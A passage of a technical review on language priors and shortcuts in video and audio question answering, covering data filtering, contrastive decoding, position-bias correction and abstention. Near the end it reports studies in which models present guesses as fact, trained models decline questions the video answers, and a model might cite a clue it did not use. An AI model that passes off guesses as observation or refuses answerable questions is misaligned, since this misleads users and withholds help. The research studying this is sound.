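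That full-set model is Video-R1, and its training differed in more than the data. In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 165,000 worked-out chains of reasoning before using reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues skipped the first stage. In their tests with 16 frames, a version with only the fine-tuning scored 50.9%, so performance had already fallen below the original model's before reinforcement learning on the full set began.

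Video-R1 also did much better in its developers' own tests than in Zhang and colleagues'. On the same three benchmarks, the developers' figures average 57.1%, 58.5% and 59.2% for 16, 32 and 64 frames, almost identical to VidGround's. The largest discrepancy is on MMVU with 16 frames, where the developers report 64.2% and Zhang and colleagues report 54.5%. Differences in prompts or in how the software extracts the answer could explain this. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the gain over the full set is too uncertain to count as evidence for filtering.

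The gain of 2.2 to 2.4 points over the original model is more reliable, but it combines the effects of filtering and reinforcement learning. Two other methods that trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning but without this filter gained 0.5 to 1.9 points. VidGround beats the better of the two by 0.5 to 1.1 points, but the methods also differ in training data and algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a run that uses their training method on unfiltered questions. The obvious control would be to train on 181,710 of these, chosen at random, with everything else the same. The size of the dataset may not matter much, because their settings (700 steps on eight GPUs, with one example per GPU) imply that training used at most about 5,600 questions, although the same settings also specify a full pass through the data.

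If filtering taught the model to use the video, the gains should be largest on questions that need it. Zhang and colleagues scored those questions separately, again using GPT-5-mini to identify them. The gains over the full-set model were 3.5, 4.5 and 5.0 points, slightly smaller than on the benchmarks as a whole. The gains over the original model were 2.3, 3.2 and 1.6 points, also not clearly different from those on the whole benchmarks.

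### Training on questions that need the audio

The AudioMCQ experiments have the control that VidGround lacks. He, Du and colleagues used their silent-audio filter to divide the questions into a weak group, which models could often answer with silent audio, and a strong group containing the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni first with supervised fine-tuning on 313,177 questions, then with reinforcement learning on others. They varied which group the questions came from. "Mixed" means a random sample of both groups.

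| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | MMAU-test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| none | all data | 78.1% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| mixed | mixed | 74.2% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| mixed | strong | 76.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| weak | strong | 78.2% | 65.3% | 69.3% |

The third and fourth rows share the same fine-tuning stage, so comparing them isolates the effect of the questions chosen for reinforcement learning fairly well. Strong questions add 2.1 to 2.5 points. The gain on MMSU is the most convincing, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions and He, Du and colleagues didn't use it to decide when to stop training. They used an expanded version of MMAU-test-mini for that, which could inflate the scores in that column. They also report that reinforcement learning on mixed questions could lower accuracy on the MMAR and MMSU questions that need audio,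 while strong questions raised it. VidGround's results don't show this pattern.

In the last row, fine-tuning on questions that models can answer when the audio is replaced with silence gave the best score on MMAU-test-mini. By the same criterion, models can also answer 54% of that benchmark's questions without the audio. Training on shortcuts can therefore raise a benchmark score if the test contains them too.

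Many entrants in the 2026 DCASE challenge trained on the strong group, but the results give little evidence of how much it helped. He, Sun and colleagues list the winner at 58.33% and a system with no fine-tuning at 57.03%. They note that no controlled comparisons separate the effects of the data from those of the underlying model.

### Looking for patterns by training on the test set

A text-only model such as GPT-5-mini finds questions it can already answer. It won't find a pattern specific to the dataset, such as one number being the usual answer, because it hasn't been trained on that dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for such patterns in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so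 every question gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it.

| Benchmark | Before training on the text | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench are about counts, sizes and directions in videos of indoor spaces, and most are generated from templates. More than half of the counting answers are "2", and a dishwasher is nearly always about the same size. MMMU, a benchmark of expert questions about images, has few patterns of this kind, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using subject knowledge from its training. Screening for answer patterns and testing a model without the images therefore detect different shortcuts.

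Models learn these patterns from training data built with the same templates. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video (20.4 points) and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it (18.8 points). Someone who saw only the score with video could easily mistake the gain for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

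They then removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, using handwritten rules that target predictable answers. On the remaining questions, called VSI-Bench-Debiased, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7% with the video and 32.0% without it, a gap of 16.7 points, up from 12.4 before the removal. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points. An automatic procedure, which repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and rescores the rest, widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

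The gap hardly changed for LLaVA-Video-7B before fine-tuning (from 10.8 to 11.0 points), as we would expect if the model had not learned the patterns. The handwritten rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable.

### What filters miss and what they throw away

As with the silent-audio filters, the choice of screening model affects which questions are flagged. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B agree on 73% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, compared with 60% expected by chance, though they report this agreement as strong. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, Qwen could answer about 15% from the text. Brown and colleagues found that their language model and a simpler statistical model flagged largely different questions.

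A filter also discards questions that the screening model guessed correctly by luck. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K correctly. If every question had four options, a model that could answer only 8% of them from the text and guessed the rest would get about the same score, 31%. In that extreme case, about three quarters of the discarded questions would need the video or image. The true share is probably lower, since many of the questions ask for a number or free text and are hard to guess.

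Checking each question several times, with the options in a different order, reduces this waste. A model guessing at random among four options is right three times in a row only 1.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter filters that combined three models and used such checks, but these didn't clearly help. With 16 frames, the simple version led to a score of 56.8%, compared with 57.0% for a stricter filter that kept 161,000 questions and 55.7% for one that kept 148,000.

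Filters also go out of date as newer models learn more, so developers have to repeat the screening. If they drop a question as soon as any model gets it right, lucky guesses will remove more good questions with each model they add. Among four-option questions that need the video, 75% would remain after screening with one model that guesses at random, 56% after two, and 42% after three.

The most serious problem may be that filtering can reverse a bias. Suppose 80 of 100 "Is the violin playing?" questions have the answer "yes", and the screening model always says "yes". The filter removes those 80 and keeps the 20 with the answer "no". A model trained on the remaining questions can learn to say "no" without using the clip. In multiple choice, it could learn to avoid the most plausible option. VidGround's separate score for questions that need the video wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-5-mini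 selected those questions in the same way, so its answer to every one of them is wrong. Ruling out that answer would help a model guess, as ruling out the least surprising option could in the DCASE challenge.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that removing questions can create new answer patterns, and they recommend repeating their test on any filtered benchmark before releasing it. The same check would work for training data. Developers could train a text-only model on part of the filtered questions and test it on the rest. If the model beat chance, they would need to balance the answers again.

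## Correcting bias when the model answers

Retraining a large model on better data is expensive, and it is impossible for people who can use the model but not train it. If they can see the model's score for each possible answer, they can correct those scores as it answers, or have the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice on the same question, once with the evidence and once with the evidence removed or damaged. It then favours the answers that the evidence makes more likely:

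corrected logit = (1 + a) · full logit − a · blind logit

The number a sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Counterfactual VQA subtracts the question's contribution in a similar way, but needs a network with specially trained branches.

For example, suppose the question is "Is the violin playing?" and the logit for "no" is fixed at 0. Without the clip, the model gives "yes" a logit of 1.4, which is a probability of 80%. The clip clearly shows the violin lying on a chair, but adding it only lowers the logit to 0.4, or 60%, so the model still wrongly answers "yes". With a = 1, the corrected logit is 2 × 0.4 − 1.4 = −0.6. This lowers the probability of "yes" to 35%, and the model correctly answers "no".

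This doesn't remove the prior. If the full logit is the prior plus whatever the evidence adds, then

(1 + a)(prior + evidence) − a · prior = prior + (1 + a) · evidence

With a = 1, the prior is unchanged and the evidence counts twice. That helps a model that gives the evidence too little weight but harms one that already weighs it correctly. Suppose the clip is dark, so the player's seemingly still arm is only weak evidence of silence, and the correct probability of "yes" is 60%. The logits are the same as before, so the corrected answer is again "no", which will be wrong 60% of the time.

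Much also depends on the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a widely used version for questions about images, adds noise to the picture instead of removing it. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested VCD on questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes":

| Question set | Accuracy | Accuracy with VCD | "Yes" answers | "Yes" answers with VCD |
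|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets, which helped where "yes" had been too rare and hurt where it was already too common. This happened because the noisy picture made the model lean towards "no", so subtracting the scores from that run pushed the answer towards "yes". Failing to find a chair in the noise is a reason to answer "no", so noise is not a neutral replacement for a picture, just as silence is not a neutral replacement for a recording. Yin and colleagues got similar gains just by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible.

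In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the correction applied by visual contrastive decoding (VCD) targets mistakes. For questions that a model had answered "yes", they measured how far VCD pushed each answer towards "no". It pushed a wrong "yes" harder than a right one in 52.3% of comparisons, which is not statistically different from chance. In image captioning, random noise of similar size worked at least as well as VCD's correction.

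### Strengthening only the relevant evidence

A question about a music video may need the sound, the picture or both, so strengthening all the evidence can strengthen a distraction. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* describes a method, RED, that first has the model classify the question from its text alone. The question may need audio, video, both, a comparison between the two, or neither. RED then measures what the relevant input adds to each answer. For audio, this is

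audio contribution = log p(answer, given question and audio) − log p(answer, given question)

and RED adds it to the log probability from the full input. Suppose the question is which instrument is audible, the sound is a violin and the picture shows a guitar. From the question alone, the model finds the two equally likely. With the sound added, "violin" gets 90%, but with sound and picture together it gets only 45%, against 55% for "guitar". The audio contribution multiplies the odds of "violin" by 9, which raises its probability from 45% to 88%.

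For questions that need both inputs, RED adds the audio and video contributions. For comparisons, it adds what the two inputs contribute together beyond the sum of their separate contributions.

RED also subtracts average scores, calculated from 100 of the benchmark's questions without their correct answers. This cancels a general bias towards one answer, but it would also weaken an accurate prior.

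On MUSIC-AVQA, RED raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 64.5% to 67.1%. The changes varied widely by question type:

| Question | Ordinary | RED | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, number | 78.6% | 79.7% | +1.1 |
| Sound, comparison | 59.3% | 65.2% | +5.9 |
| Picture, number | 71.9% | 68.1% | −3.8 |
| Picture, location | 84.2% | 82.1% | −2.1 |
| Both, existence | 75.5% | 80.1% | +4.6 |
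| Both, location | 47.4% | 60.5% | +13.1 |
| Both, number | 54.2% | 57.2% | +3.0 |
| Both, comparison | 57.0% | 58.9% | +1.9 |
| Both, timing | 43.1% | 47.3% | +4.2 |

The model did worse on both kinds of question that need only the picture. It may already have given the picture the right weight, so that counting the picture twice gave it too much. Subtracting average scores could also have penalised answers such as "two", which really are common.

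Choosing the right evidence clearly matters on the full test, where deliberately using the wrong type reduced accuracy to 59.5%, below that of the unmodified model. Its importance is less clear on MUSIC-AVQA-Hard, the 2,508 questions left after removing those that GPT-4o answered correctly twice from one frame. RED raised accuracy there from 31.9% to 40.5%, but using the wrong evidence still raised it to 36.8%, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the relevant input. The filter probably removed many questions with common answers, so any change that moves the model away from them could help. RED also lowered accuracy on counting from sound in this set, from 59.7% to 47.1%.

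Edited clips give better evidence of grounding. The researchers replaced the soundtrack or the picture in clips from AVHBench, a set of yes/no questions, and averaged the results over three models. When the question needed the sound and the new soundtrack reversed the right answer, the models without RED answered both versions correctly in 28.0% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With RED, they did so in 58.3%. On these questions, replacing the irrelevant picture changed 26.3% of answers without RED and 9.2% with it. RED also helped in the same ways on questions that needed the picture, but by less.

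### Correcting preferences for answer positions

In multiple choice, a model can also favour an option because of its position. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) measured this by blanking the video, the question or the text of the options, one at a time, to make the questions impossible to answer. An unbiased model should then choose each position equally often, but Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option.

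Their method, BOLD, combines the probabilities from the three kinds of run into an estimate of the model's preference for each position. It then divides the model's ordinary probabilities by that estimate:

corrected probability ∝ ordinary probability / estimated preference

Suppose there are four options, and the estimated preference is 50% for the second and about 17% for each of the others. If the model assigns 30% to the first option and 45% to the second, dividing each probability by the estimated preference for that option gives about 1.8 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the first is chosen.

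BOLD raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 34.7% to 37.2% on STAR, a benchmark about everyday situations, and from 50.0% to 51.8% on NExT-QA. It changed the accuracy of SeViLA, which already had little position bias, by at most about 0.3 points on any of four benchmarks. A weighted version gained slightly more, including the paper's largest improvement, a relative gain of 7.94% (about 2.8 points) on STAR. This version needs the correct answers to some questions, because it chooses its weights so that the model finds the right option equally well in every position.

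BOLD can't correct a model's preference for an option because of its content, such as the wok in the question about cooking oil. BOLD also probably matters less for recent models, since shuffling the options barely changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy.

### Declining to answer

A system can also leave the model's answers unchanged but withhold those likely to be wrong. It needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which it declines to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong has 40% coverage and 5% risk.

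The simplest confidence score is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer. A language prior can make this score misleading, because a model that has learned that the answer is nearly always "yes" will be confident even if the clip shows otherwise. *Knowing When to Answer* therefore proposes Adaptive Confidence Refinement (ACR), which adds two small networks to a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. One estimates the probability r that the answer is correct, and the other sets a weight w between 0 and 1:

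confidence = w · highest probability + (1 − w) · r

If the highest probability is 0.9, r is 0.3 and w is 0.4, the confidence is 0.54. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would then decline a question it would otherwise have answered.

The researchers trained the two networks on validation questions and tested ACR with QA-TIGER on the frequent (head) and rare (tail) answers of MUSIC-AVQA-R. This is the highest coverage possible at each level of risk:

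| Risk allowed | Head, highest probability | Head, ACR | Tail, highest probability | Tail, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 34.3% | 36.2% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| 20% | 63.6% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

ACR adds at most about 2 points of coverage except at the 1% risk level, where coverage in the tail jumps from 0.2% to 6.5%. At that level, though, a few confident mistakes can have a large effect on coverage because only 1 answer in 100 may be wrong. Even with ACR, the model would have to decline about 85% of the questions with rare answers to keep the risk to 5%.

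These figures are also a best case, because the thresholds were chosen on the test questions, separately for head and tail. A real system couldn't set a separate threshold for rare answers without knowing the right answer. The researchers also tested thresholds chosen on other questions, and report that the actual risk stayed close to the target.

ACR doesn't change the model, but developers can also train a model to detect when a question doesn't fit the video. *Admitting Ignorance Helps the Video Question Answering Models to Answer* (Li, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) creates such questions by swapping in one from another video or changing an important word, such as "man" to "woman". In multiple choice, it adds the option "not given", which is the right answer for altered questions. The original right answer stays among the options, so a model that still picks it is wrong. The share of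 altered questions falls to zero during training, because a fixed share made the model answer "unknown" to hard questions it should have answered.

This raised the accuracy of InternVideo, a pretrained video model, by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six datasets. VideoLLaMA2, which is built on a language model, gained only 0.5 and 0.6 points on two datasets. Randomly dropping or reordering words in the questions lowered accuracy, so the gains don't come merely from more varied wording. But the gains were measured on ordinary test questions, so they don't show that the models relied less on a language prior.

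How often the models recognised altered questions is more direct evidence, and the results were uneven. On TGIF-Action, which asks about repeated actions in short clips, the larger InternVideo model chose "not given" for 50.0% of questions swapped in from a different video and 49.6% of those with a changed word. On MSVD-QA, it recognised 95.5% of swapped questions. All-in-one-B, another video model, recognised 89.7% of swapped questions on TGIF-Action but only 23.6% of those with a changed word, so it usually missed a single wrong detail.

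### When to use a prior

Guessing from a true prior, such as an 80% chance that the violin is playing, can be better than declining to answer. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, guessing at exactly 80% is no better or worse than declining. The choice also depends on whether the user knows that the answer is a guess.

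In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models say when they are guessing. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 clips. The video settles the answer to 661 questions, gives no useful evidence for 631, and gives only clues for 429. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question asks what work comes next. The clip ends too early to show it, but the finished floor narrows the possibilities. A good response gives a likely answer and says it is a guess.

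With ordinary prompts, ten models gave the answer supported by the clues on an average of 76.8% of these partial-evidence questions, but presented it as a guess on only 1.1%. Without the video, they still gave that answer on 47.6%. Many of the answers could therefore have come from the wording and general knowledge, yet the models presented nearly all of them as fact. A user can't tell whether such an answer came directly from the video, from an inference based on a clue or from a prior.

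Telling the models that they could answer, guess or decline helped some of them. GPT-6.1 Terra gave a suitable guess on 49.8% of the partial-evidence questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B did so on only 1.6% and declined to answer 51.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions, changing only the target answers for the 147 questions with partial evidence. In one version, the target answer was that the video doesn't determine the answer. In the other, it was "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue.

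| Response, with all three choices offered | Before | Trained to decline | Trained to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable guess, partial evidence | 1.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Declined, partial evidence | 51.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Declined, answer visible | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| Declined, no useful evidence | 86.8% | 99.2% | 87.3% |

Training the model only to decline made it withhold many answers that the video supported. Training it to guess avoided this, but the model sometimes hedged about things that were plainly visible. This lowered its score on questions with a visible answer by about 5 points.

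Adding "probably" to a guess doesn't mean the guess is based on the video. A third version, trained to guess under both the ordinary instructions and those offering three choices, gave suitable guesses on 50.2% of the partial-evidence questions. But when the researchers replaced the video with a blank clip, it declined to answer only 63.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% before fine-tuning. Naming the clue gives the user something to check, but a model could name a plausible clue that it didn't use. Editing the clue out of the clip would test this, because a guess that depends on the finished floor should change when the floor is no longer visible.
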